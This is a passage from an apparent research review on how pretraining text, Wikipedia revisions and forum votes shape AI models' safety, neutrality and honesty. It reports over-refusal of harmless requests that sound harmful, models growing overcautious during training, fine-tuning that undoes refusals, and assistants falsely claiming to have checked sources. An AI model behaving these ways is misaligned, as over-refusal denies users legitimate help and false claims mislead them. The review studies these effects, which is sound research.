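| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with written refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the written refusals reduced harmful compliance by 8.5 percentage points, or about a quarter. Maini and colleagues added each kind of text on top of the previous ones, so the refusals may have had a larger or smaller effect in a different order. The main benefit was making refusals more durable, since ordinary safety training had already produced them in every model.

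The second row fits the idea that a model learns to recognise harm by reading about it. A model that had seen only the safest pages answered more harmful requests than one trained on ordinary text. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again found that safe text alone produced the least safe base model. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models started with safe text and had the refusals and rewritten pages added after 20% or 60% of training. The safe-only model there had seen neither harmful pages nor refusals, so the result doesn't show which of them it needed.

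It is less clear whether written refusals also cause over-refusal. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and report no apparent loss of helpfulness, yet their introduction mentions a modest loss from over-refusal. Sam and colleagues found that models trained on the safety material earlier complied more often with ordinary requests, but such requests rarely contain the alarming words that trigger mistaken refusals.

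In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) further trained SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It then answered more than 75% of a separate set of harmful requests. Written refusals seem to help a model keep refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless data, but they don't stop someone from deliberately training it to comply.

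### Which part of a refusal does the teaching

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part of a refusal causes over-refusal. They split the refusals in 256 safety examples into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that followed it. They then trained base models on the statement, the reason or both, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. In one version, the reason named the requested act, for example "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behaviour is illegal".

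For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, two tests of each kind gave these ranges:

| Training refusals contained | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 2% | 39–41% |
| Statement only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| Reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
| Reason naming the act | 4–5% | 72–80% |

The model trained on both the stock statement and the reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained only on the reasons explained how, but still warned against blowing up a house. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statement leads a model to react to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. However, leaving out the statement made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests. The increase was larger for Mistral, another of the four models they trained.

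This is fairly good news for natural data, because the polite formula, the part of a refusal that human text most lacks, also causes much of the over-refusal. Reasons are easier to find in human text. A forum reply such as "don't do this, my cousin lost two fingers" explains a danger without the formula, and readers can upvote it. However, the reasons in the experiment came from refusals written for safety training and edited by a language model, so forum warnings might teach less, especially when they are sarcastic or wrong.

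According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions (2025)*, OpenAI used refusal training for its model o3 and switched to "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking. The newer approach focuses on whether the assistant's output is safe, so a borderline request can get a partial answer. Human writers give partial answers too. A chemistry teacher may explain why two cleaning products are dangerous together and leave out the quantities that would make the most gas. Readers will upvote her explanation if it is clear, but most won't notice what she left out, so they can't reward her for it when they vote.

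## Wikipedia revisions as evidence of neutrality and accuracy

Unlike forum voters, who choose their own criteria, Wikipedia's editors follow written policies, two of which come close to describing honesty. One is the neutral point of view policy, which Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) quote at length in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Under this policy, editors describe disputes without taking sides, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, state uncontested facts plainly, avoid judgemental words, and show how much support each view has.

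The other policy, verifiability, requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. An editor who has seen that a museum has closed can't add this until a reliable source reports it. For years the policy included the phrase "verifiability, not truth" to summarize this rule.

Editors break both policies and argue over what the policies require. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues mention the article on clean coal technology, where editors made 142 rewrites of 39 facts over three years. But a developer who doubts an edit can still compare it with the policies.

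### From a revision to a pair

A developer can make pairs from Wikipedia's edit history by taking two successive versions of an article, finding the sentences that differ, and matching each old sentence with the new one most like it. The pairs show what an editor changed but not why. Many editors explain their changes in a short comment, such as "NPOV" for neutral point of view. Tags can also help explain changes. Wikipedia's software adds some automatically, for example when one editor undoes another's change, and editors can tag a whole article's neutrality as disputed.

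*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) presents the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, a collection of 423,823 revisions whose editors cited neutrality in their comments. In one, an editor changed "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR" to "Most of the gameplay is based on DDR". The edit kept the claim that the gameplay resembles DDR's but removed the accusation of theft.

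The researchers dropped revisions that changed more than one sentence or more than half the words, and those that only fixed spelling or grammar. About 180,000 pairs remained. They read 500 of these and classed 5.6% as noise. They also dropped edits that added references, so a model can learn very little about verifiability from the corpus.

A factual correction has the same form. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) gives an example from the article on the boxer Diego Corrales. An editor changed the description of his father from Puerto Rican to African American and that of his mother from Dominican to Mexican.

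A model can learn more general lessons from the neutrality edit than from the factual one. After training on enough neutrality edits, it can learn that "pilfered" is a loaded word and recognise similar words in sentences it has never seen. But the wording of the Corrales sentences doesn't show which version is correct. A model that learns to prefer the second has learned a fact about one boxer, and it won't get better at judging other facts unless it also learns to check a source.

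### Finding and fixing biased words

In an early study of neutrality edits, *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) found two main kinds of bias. Framing bias uses praising or one-sided words, such as "pilfered". Epistemological bias makes a claim seem more or less certain than it should, for example by saying that an author "reveals" a conspiracy when he only alleges one.

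Recasens and colleagues gave people and a computer system sentences in which an editor had changed a single word for neutrality, and asked which word it was. People found it 37% of the time and the system 34%. Pryzant and colleagues repeated the test with their larger corpus. Recasens and colleagues' method reached 62%, a newer neural network 76%, and crowdworkers 54%. The edits follow a pattern that a trained model can recognise better than untrained readers can. Still, the test is easier than real editing, because every sentence contains a word that an editor objected to.

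Practice seems to matter for people as well. Editors with less than a month's experience made 15% of the neutrality edits, compared with 34% of a random sample of edits. A developer who trains on these revisions therefore relies mostly on the judgement of people with some experience applying the policy. Developers can't assume that forum voters have similar experience.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models could detect biased sentences without special training. They gave three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, 300 sentences, half of them biased originals and half editors' rewrites. The best combination of model and prompt classified 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying the text of Wikipedia's policy or ten labelled examples on the same topic made no significant difference. The models tended to react to strong words. For example, GPT-4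 flagged "hypocrite" in a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

Noisy labels explain little of this. If 5.6% of pairs are noise, a perfect judge would still classify about 97% of sentences correctly. A bigger problem may be that editors often fix one phrase and leave others, so a sentence labelled neutral still contains bias. *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (Hube and Fetahu, 2018) reports much better results on statements annotated for bias, with 92% of the statements its classifier flagged being biased. That figure excludes the biased statements the classifier missed, so it isn't directly comparable. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested only models from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

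GPT-4 did better at rewriting sentences that an editor had already flagged. It removed 79% of the words that editors removed, but editors had cut only 37% of the words it removed. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence, while editors added or removed fewer than 4. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 mostly added them. In one case the editor removed only the word "unfortunately", while GPT-4 made many other changes.

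In a blind comparison, 147 crowdworkers judged GPT-4's heavier rewrites more neutral than the editors' about 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. GPT-4 had also tidied grammar and style, which may have influenced the judgements of neutrality. A preference model trained on the crowdworkers' choices would learn to favour extensive rewriting, while one trained on the editors' revisions would learn to favour small cuts.

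The editors weren't always better judges of neutrality than GPT-4. One original sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions said that the clinic "claims to treat" them. A preference pair made from the editor's revision would label the stronger medical claim as the neutral one.

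### Neutral words and neutral answers

Besides neutral wording, the policy requires an article to include the important views and show how much support each one has. Hoffmann and colleagues give two answers to the question of whether the United States should lower its drinking age. The first said that a strong movement wanted change and that most countries set the limit at 18. Someone checking individual words would probably pass it, but it scored 2 out of 5 for neutrality because it left out the other side. The second explained the case for each age limit and scored 4.33.

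Edits to single sentences can't do much about such omissions, and researchers who use the policy for rewriting often exclude them on purpose. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) told models to make sentences more neutral without adding facts, sources or viewpoints. This is a sensible precaution, since a model without sources might invent what it adds, but a one-sided sentence can become more polite and still be one-sided.

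Hoffmann and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, commissioned whole answers instead of collecting edits. Four writers researched contested topics and wrote answers, some neutral and some deliberately slanted. They criticised each other's drafts, usually for one to three rounds, and 14 annotators then scored the results. The finished dataset has only 300 examples on 89 topics. The researchers first trained a language model, PaLM 2, to imitate the 132 best answers. They then used all 300 to train a reward model and improved the assistant further with reinforcement learning. All three versions in this table also received written instructions to be neutral:

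| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral answers | Answers with supporting details | Oversimplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81% | 37% | 58% |
| Imitation | 97% | 58% | 31% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 99% | 85% | 8% |

The results were about as good on 30 topics that didn't appear in the training data. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with the human labels on neutrality only 95% of the time, so the increase from 97% to 99% may not mean much. The gains in detail and nuance are large enough to take more seriously. But none of the three measures tests whether the supporting details are true, so an assistant could score well by adding a plausible statistic even if it is false.

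Nobody has trained the same assistant on 300 commissioned answers and on 180,000 edits, so these results don't show that the edits are worse. The four writers had read Wikipedia's policy and tried to follow it, which shows that a developer can use the policy without the revisions. Commissioning answers also let the researchers depart from the policy. They left out topics with a scientific consensus and topics that put people's dignity in question. They also chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, although an encyclopedia would. This may help readers understand each other, but it would be a poor rule for questions about vaccines, which is presumably one reason the researchers left out topics with a scientific consensus.

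### Claims that change with the evidence

Schuster and colleagues made better use of factual edits by adding claims to check them against. They started with about 200 million revisions of popular articles and articles on COVID-19, and used a classifier to pick out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed 35% of these as factual, meaning that someone could write a claim that one version supported and the other didn't.

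Paid annotators then wrote such claims, usually two for each revision. One claim might be that Corrales's mother was Mexican, which the old sentence refutes and the new one supports. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, contains about 326,000 pairs of a claim and a sentence from real revisions, plus 163,000 pairs that use sentences annotators altered themselves. It therefore mixes natural records with purpose-made labels.

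This design forces a model to read the evidence, because one sentence supports a claim and a nearly identical one contradicts it. The researchers tested how often models changed their verdict when a small edit to the evidence reversed the right answer. A model trained on FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset, did so in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. Claims based on real revisions remained the hardest, and the best model judged 89% of them correctly.

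VitaminC sensibly doesn't label the newer sentence as better, because many revisions are updates and the old sentence was true when it was written. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that about 47% of the real revisions change a number, and numbers such as sales and case counts go out of date quickly. A preference model trained to favour newer versions would score last year's correct figure as if it were false.

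Newer sentences can also contain new mistakes. In one VitaminC example, an article first gave Toyota's Prius sales as 4.7 million through September 2014, and the revised version gave 5.264 million through July 2014. Total sales can't have fallen between July and September, so at least one sentence is wrong. The editor may have mistyped the year. The annotators' claims were about whether sales were above or below 5 million, so the date didn't affect the labels.

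Even a correct label shows only that a claim agrees with a sentence. Another revision replaced the statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling this a superstition. VitaminC therefore labels the claim that such weight gain is a myth as supported. Veterinary research generally finds that neutered cats and dogs are more prone to becoming overweight, so a model that accepts the claim is wrong about the animals even though it interpreted the sentence correctly.

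### What reverted vandalism can teach

Reverted vandalism gives a more reliable ordering, because the restored text is nearly always better than the vandalized text. Askell and colleagues built their pairs only from reverts that editors made soon after the suspected vandalism, and they included only the sections of the page that had changed. Each example consisted of the page title, the section title and the text, without links, citations or data tables.

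The paper's examples of vandalism include misleading, counterfactual and irrelevant text. If a page says that a town with one primary school has 12 million inhabitants, a model can detect that the figure conflicts with the rest of the section, or with what it learned about towns from ordinary text. Training on millions of such pairs should teach a preference model to give gross falsehoods lower scores. But vandals also type obscenities and rows of repeated letters, so the model learns to penalize these much simpler features too. The pairs don't distinguish a false date from a swear word, so a model could do well on many of them without judging whether anything is true.

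Other editors are less likely to notice subtle errors. If someone changes the population from 12,000 to 13,000, the edit looks like an update from a new census, and editors who do fix it may not call it vandalism. A reader could check the number against the cited census, but the training text no longer contains the citation, so the model has to judge by plausibility when both numbers are plausible.

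The pairs also teach very little about uncertainty. Editors state uncontested facts without hedging, as the neutrality policy requires, and vandals usually state false figures the same way. Neither version includes phrases like "probably" or "I'm about 70% sure", so the comparison can't reward a writer for judging accurately how much she knows. Askell and colleagues found that training on these pairs helped preference models learn later tasks from fewer examples, but that benefit doesn't depend on learning to express doubt.

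### When the wrong version survives

Reverts that have nothing to do with vandalism are less trustworthy. *StRE* (2019), by Sarkar, Reddy and colleagues, therefore judges an edit by how much of it survives:

quality = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into another. An edit scores 1 if it survives in full and −1 if someone reverses it completely. The researchers averaged each edit's score over up to ten later revisions and called the edit damaging if the average was below zero. By this standard, 28% of 21.8 million edits to pages related to computer science were damaging. The researchers trained a model to predict this label from the text alone. On four groups of pages, it scored between 0.87 and 0.95 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for Wikipedia's own scoring service.

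Ten revisions is a short period for testing whether an edit is true. If someone adds a false date and an editor removes it after eight revisions, its average score is (8 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.6, so the false date counts as a good edit. An error might survive much longer on a page that few people read.

In an edit war, two sides keep restoring their own version. If a developer turned every revert into a preference pair, an even war would produce equal numbers of pairs favouring each version, and the Bradley-Terry model would give them equal scores. If one version were restored six times and the other five, the first would score higher by ln(6/5), or about 0.18. Wikipedia's rules generally forbid an editor from reverting a page more than three times in 24 hours, so the side with more editors has an advantage whether or not it has better sources. Sarkar and colleagues' measure gives a similar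 result for an even war, since edits on both sides average out near zero.

Editors also revert newcomers who mean well. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, examines why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had fallen since 2007. Newcomers were about as likely as before to be acting in good faith, but established editors, often using semi-automated tools, rejected more of their work. Those newcomers were then less likely to stay. Many of the rejected edits may have broken a rule on sourcing or style, so the reverts weren't necessarily wrong. But a preference model trained on these reverts would learn to give lower scores to text that doesn't follow Wikipedia's conventions, including true statements by people who didn't know how to cite them. As these newcomers leave, the remaining editors have more influence over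 which version counts as better.

If the remaining editors share a political outlook, their revisions could slant in one direction. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu looked for such a slant in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) by counting phrases that one American party's politicians use much more than the other's. Articles on American politics leaned towards the Democrats in Wikipedia's early years, but the average lean later shrank. Most of the change came from new articles that leaned the other way, while existing articles largely kept their original slant. This counts against treating each revision as a step towards neutrality.

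Other evidence suggests that revision can reduce bias. When Greenstein and Zhu later compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica* did, but the difference was smaller for articles that editors had revised more. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study by Pavalanathan and colleagues in which flagging an article for bias, and the edits that followed, reduced its biased language.

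Estimates of the slant's current size depend on how it is measured. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado used a language model to rate how positively Wikipedia's articles mention public figures. Right-leaning figures tended to appear in somewhat more negative contexts. But an article about a politician convicted of fraud will read negatively however fairly editors write it. Counting phrases has a similar weakness, because one party's favourite phrase may also be the standard term. Neither method can easily separate slant in the editors' wording from slant in their sources or from the events themselves. The evidence makes some slant likely, at least on American politics, but it doesn't show how much of that slant a preference model would learn.

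Some errors survive because no editor compares the two articles that contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact elsewhere in it. For example, the article on a building might give a different opening date from the article on its architect. Both dates may have sources and may have survived hundreds of revisions. In preference pairs made from one article at a time, both would count as good text.

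### Neutral, sourced and honest

Wikipedia's policies deal mainly with the first part of Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty, which is making accurate statements. The habits a model learns from VitaminC are useful for an assistant that answers from documents, because it should notice when its source contradicts what it remembers. But Wikipedia's verifiability policy only requires that a reliable source has published the statement, so an editor who repeats a newspaper's mistake has followed the policy. If an assistant has good reason to think the newspaper is wrong and repeats the mistake without saying so, it has misled the user, even if it cites the newspaper correctly.

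Neutral wording can also hide something true. In one of Pryzant and colleagues' pairs, an editor changed "exploitation" to "use" in a sentence about a man's "exploitation of leased labor". If the man did exploit those workers, the new sentence is more neutral but less informative. Pryzant and colleagues note that a better system would know when a biased-sounding presupposition is true. Under the policy, an article shouldn't even call genocide evil, though it may report that a named person has done so. This is a reasonable rule for an encyclopedia with thousands of authors, but an assistant should give a straight answer to a user who asks whether genocide is wrong.

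Wikipedia's revisions contain almost no examples of the other two parts of honesty. The first is that an assistant has to say how sure it is, but Wikipedia's articles mostly report how sure other people are. The second is that it has to be truthful about what it knows and can do. Wikipedia's editors keep statements about themselves out of articles, and an assistant could not learn from any published source whether it has just read a document or is guessing at the contents. An assistant could therefore learn everything possible from these revisions and still claim to have checked a source that it never opened.

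## Training experiments: forum votes tested on harmlessness and honesty

Even if few votes or edits concern harm, a preference model might learn something about harm from millions of them. Its ability to recognize harm might also come from the language model it started as. Training experiments are the best way to find out, but many of them test votes only as a first stage before training on purpose-made labels.

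In their 2021 experiments on preference model pre-training, Askell and colleagues used their Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia pairs to prepare models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters for seven tasks with labelled examples. One task was to judge which of two summaries was better. Another, HellaSwag, was to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The other five were ethics tests on commonsense morality, justice, duty, virtue and utilitarianism.

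Large models did better on average when they trained on natural pairs before training on either 500 or 5,000 labelled pairs. Each of the three sources alone helped the largest model, and so did a mixture. These results are good evidence that natural pairs are a cheap way to get more out of a small set of labels.

The result is much weaker evidence that votes can teach right and wrong. The researchers averaged the results over all seven tasks, so an average gain of 2 points could mean 2 points on every task, or 7 points each on summaries and HellaSwag and nothing on ethics. Even a gain on the ethics tests wouldn't mean that the model had learned ethics from votes, because it learned from the labelled examples which actions counted as acceptable. A year later, Bai and colleagues also trained their preference model on votes first, then on crowdworkers' comparisons, which defined what it should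 prefer.

### Votes without purpose-made labels

Wang and colleagues, who include developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, also tested preference models before training them on any purpose-made labels. They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 800,000 pairs from each. One test was RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness labeled mainly by GPT-4, with some human checking.

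| Source of the votes | Pairs ranked correctly on RMB |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 76.7% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics site only | 75.0% |
| Quora | 66.1% |
| Reddit | 59.5% |

ArmoRM, an existing reward model from other researchers, scored 72.3%, so Stack Exchange votes did well for data that nobody collected for this purpose. But the RMB score combines helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two count equally, 76.7% could mean about 77% on each, or 88% on helpfulness and 65% on harmlessness.

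The 17-point gap between Stack Exchange and Reddit probably comes from differences in the votes and texts, since the starting model and the number of pairs were the same. Stack Exchange's stricter moderation may explain part of it. The ranking changes on another benchmark, RewardBench, where Reddit beat Quora by 77.0% to 69.0%. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset also uses Reddit votes, but it might do better than the Reddit sample here because the Stanford researchers chose well-moderated communities and took posting times into account.

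### Recognising false statements

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. In one test, the preference model had to score accurate replies higher than versions with factual errors inserted. At every model size, the loss on this test fell roughly as a power of the number of training pairs, N, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same proportion. If the loss were proportional to N^(−0.1), for example, each doubling would cut it by 7%, and an increase from 1 million to 15 million pairs would cut it by 24%.

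Models trained on votes alone reached around 90% accuracy on this test. After the researchers fine-tuned these models on purpose-made labels, accuracy was between 79% and 85%, depending on the model and the labels. On this measure, Stack Exchange votes seem to have been better training data for accuracy than the labels were.

In one example from Chatbot Arena, a visitor asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The visitor preferred a reply that claimed to prove it. The other reply correctly disproved it by pointing out that 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The vote-trained model scored the correct reply 2.6 points higher, which corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that it would be preferred. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how often the model does better than visitors, but it does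 show that a model trained on bystander votes can rank a correct reply above a wrong one that the person asking preferred.

As training continued, the largest model improved on all six sets of questions with checkable answers, which included code, mathematics and difficult science, while the smallest improved on none. A plausible explanation is that the votes taught the models to favour correct answers, but only the largest had enough knowledge to identify them when the questions were hard.

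All these tests concern accuracy, the simplest part of honesty. They don't check whether a model gives lower scores to overconfident guesses or to false claims of having looked something up, which is where Bai and colleagues' preference model failed.

### Gains on code and gains on harmlessness

Wang and colleagues then measured how much votes help when a developer also has purpose-made labels. They used three label sets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). On each set, they fine-tuned one model that had already trained on the votes and one that hadn't. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly, without votes and then with them, corrected for length and formatting.

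| Test and model size | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 72 billion | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
| RMB harmlessness, 72 billion | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |
| Code, 7 billion | 57.68 → 60.96 | 59.21 → 62.94 | 65.35 → 67.76 |
| RMB harmlessness, 7 billion | 72.73 → 73.99 | 69.74 → 70.92 | 62.86 → 63.79 |

Training first on votes improved the larger model's code judgements by an average of 4.2 points and lowered harmlessness by 0.2. The smaller model gained an average of 3.1 points on code and 1.1 on harmlessness. Its score on RewardBench's safety section rose with two of the three label sets, from 90.7% to 94.5% with HelpSteer2 and from 90.9% to 92.0% with RLHFlow, but fell from 91.8% to 89.5% with UltraFeedback.

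Forum votes helped more with routine quality than with harmlessness, but the difference is smaller than the larger model's HelpSteer2 result suggests. The 8.6-point gain on code in that result is the largest of the six, and the larger model's gains shrank as the number of purpose-made labels grew. Changes of about one point on harmlessness could easily be chance.

The larger model's scores on RMB harmlessness started between 60% and 70%, much like its scores on code, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. The test itself may be part of the problem. Without any votes, the larger model did worse on it than the smaller one with all three label sets, and the biggest label set gave the lowest scores. RMB's harmlessness section mixes dangerous requests with ones that only look dangerous, so a model that becomes more cautious can score higher on the first kind and lower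 on the second.

### Dangerous requests and harmless lookalikes

Another benchmark, RM-Bench, separates harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. A preference model should score a refusal above an answer when someone asks how to poison a colleague, but an answer above a refusal when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process.

Before training on any purpose-made labels, the vote-trained models were very good at preferring refusals of harmful requests. The two larger ones also scored above 90% on RewardBench's safety section. But as training continued, their loss rose on harmless requests that looked harmful. One passage in the paper by Wang and colleagues mixes up the names of the two halves of the test, but the rest of the paper supports this reading.

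This result is the opposite of what would be expected if programming votes had taught the model to penalise all refusals, which was the worry. Such a model would have done badly on harmful requests and well on harmless requests that resemble them.

A rising loss doesn't always mean more mistakes, because each mistake adds more to the loss as a model becomes more confident. But Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell late in training on every safety test except the one with truly harmful requests, so the models probably started to rank more lookalikes wrongly.

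They suspect that the models became wary of knowledge that someone could misuse in another setting. A question about weapons in a video game might draw on facts about real ones. Voters may also have encouraged caution directly, since a good Stack Exchange answer sometimes advises the asker against their plan. The votes on insecure Java code cast doubt on this, because the popular answer there was often the dangerous one.

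Length might explain the pattern even if the model learned nothing about harm. Early in training, the vote-trained model ranked 82% of Stack Exchange pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the latter pairs then rose steadily as it relied less on length. Refusals are usually short, so a model that stops favouring long replies will tend to score refusals higher, whether the request is dangerous or harmless. Comparing refusals with answers of the same length would help to test this.

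The extra caution, whatever its cause, went away after fine-tuning on any of the three label sets, including the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2. The larger vote-trained model then ranked 97% to 98% of the lookalike pairs correctly, and 97% to 99% of the pairs with truly harmful requests.

### What the base model brings

A model fine-tuned without forum votes can do just as well on the truly harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on HelpSteer2 alone, using only the helpfulness scores as labels, it ranked the refusal higher in 99.65% of cases at both model sizes. A few thousand such comparisons might include some refusals, but more likely Qwen2.5 could already distinguish the requests that should be refused. This wouldn't be unusual, since some base models refuse harmful requests before any training as assistants.

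Askell and colleagues saw something similar in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave language models a prompt containing 14 made-up conversations with a helpful assistant. None of the conversations included a refusal, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour when they wrote the assistant's replies in new conversations. The models must have learned this from ordinary text.

The results for mathematics votes fit the same explanation. On RMB, a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored within two points of one trained on the whole network, although the mathematics site presumably gets very few requests for help with a crime. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. But the mathematics votes may only have taught the model to score good answers highly, while its standard for a good answer to a dangerous request came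 from Qwen2.5.

There is direct evidence that preference models keep some of the values of the language model they started as. In earlier work, Christian and others noticed that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave very different scores to possible answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama preferred versions of "Freedom".

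Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, testing ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers found the same leanings in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions trained only to predict text.

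They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, and training on roughly 100,000 pairs closed most of it. With a different set of 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 leaned even further towards relationships than Gemma's, and still differed from the Llama models after 106,000 pairs.

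Wang and colleagues also started all their vote-trained models from Qwen2.5. They used more than a hundred times as many pairs, which might be enough to remove an inherited tendency if the pairs were relevant to it. But votes on programming and mathematics rarely involve a choice between refusing to help with a crime and helping, so training on them may leave the model's existing refusal behavior mostly unchanged.

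The comparison has limits. Christian and colleagues scored single words, and a reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" doesn't necessarily treat refusals any differently. Their own reward models started from versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that developers had already trained to follow instructions. They also trained only small added components instead of every parameter, which may preserve more of the original model.

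An assistant can inherit these leanings twice, because both the assistant and its preference model start as language models. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, the trained assistant's probability of giving a reply is

P(after) ∝ P(before) × e^(β × score),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose an assistant faced with the question about the former partner's messages starts out refusing three times for every time it gives a method. If voters' choices make the preference model score the method higher by ln 4, or 1.39 points, and β is 1, the odds of a refusal change from 3 to 1 to 3 to 4, and the assistant refuses 43% of the time. If the preference model has inherited some dislike of the method, so that the gap is only ln 2, the odds are 3 to 2 and it refuses 60% of the time. A developer who measured only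 the assistant's behaviour couldn't tell how much of this caution came from the votes.

Existing reward models from different developers also share some leanings. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the answers that seven of them favoured on opinion surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Overall similarity to people's answers varied greatly by model, but the models largely matched the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Similar pretraining text or similar preference data could explain this overlap, and three of the seven models came from the same project.

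### Separating votes from the base model

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a reward model's performance doesn't depend only on its base model. They used an existing reward model to score pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on pairs where voters had preferred the lower-scoring answer. The trained model ranked most benchmark pairs incorrectly. When they used the pairs where votes and scores disagreed most, it got 15.8% right on RewardBench.

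Safety is one of RewardBench's four sections. If the sections count equally, the model would have had to average less than 5% on the other three to reach 50% on safety. So it almost certainly learned to score harmful answers above refusals, although it started from the same base model as the others. The researchers had selected pairs that clashed with an assistant's standards, so training on ordinary votes wouldn't have this effect. But the result suggests that even if a base model can already distinguish safe replies from harmful ones, the training pairs can determine which it scores higher.

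The gap between Stack Exchange and Reddit also suggests that the choice of votes matters, though we can't tell from RMB's mixed score whether it matters for harm. The models' growing caution towards harmless requests that resemble harmful ones must depend on training, since the base model was the same throughout. Training could have taught them that caution or strengthened a tendency they already had.

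A control experiment could show whether the preference for refusals came from the votes or the base model. It would train the same base model on pairs of right and wrong answers to arithmetic problems, labelled by a program, so that the labels favoured good answers without reflecting any forum's opinions. If this model favoured refusals as strongly as the vote-trained one, the preference probably came from the base model; otherwise, it probably came from the votes. Shuffling the votes at random wouldn't be an adequate control, because a model trained on random labels would give meaningless scores even if the base model had learned to recognise harm.

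The researcher should repeat both kinds of training with a base model whose training text predates chatbots, such as Pythia. If Pythia learned to prefer refusals when trained on votes but not when trained on arithmetic, that would be strong evidence that the preference came from the votes. She could then retrain it without the pairs from threads about weapons, drugs, security and similar subjects, to see whether the preference disappeared. If it survived, Pythia must have learned it from the votes indirectly, through something like a general preference for careful answers.

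### How purpose-made safety labels compare

Purpose-made labels are also less directly about safety than they might seem. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, audited 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, the public comparison dataset from Bai and colleagues' work. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each reply as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It classified the rejected reply as safe in 87.2% of the pairs, so at most 12.8%, or about 6,300 pairs, could have shown a safe reply preferred to an unsafe one.

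Much of this arises because HH-RLHF also records judgements of helpfulness, not because of labelling error. When a crowdworker compares two cake recipes, for example, both are normally safe. Kumar and colleagues also found that the rejected reply was often the safer one, because "rejected" could just mean less helpful. The audit may have missed some useful pairs, since a reply that tells someone to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets might not break any rule in the judge's policy.

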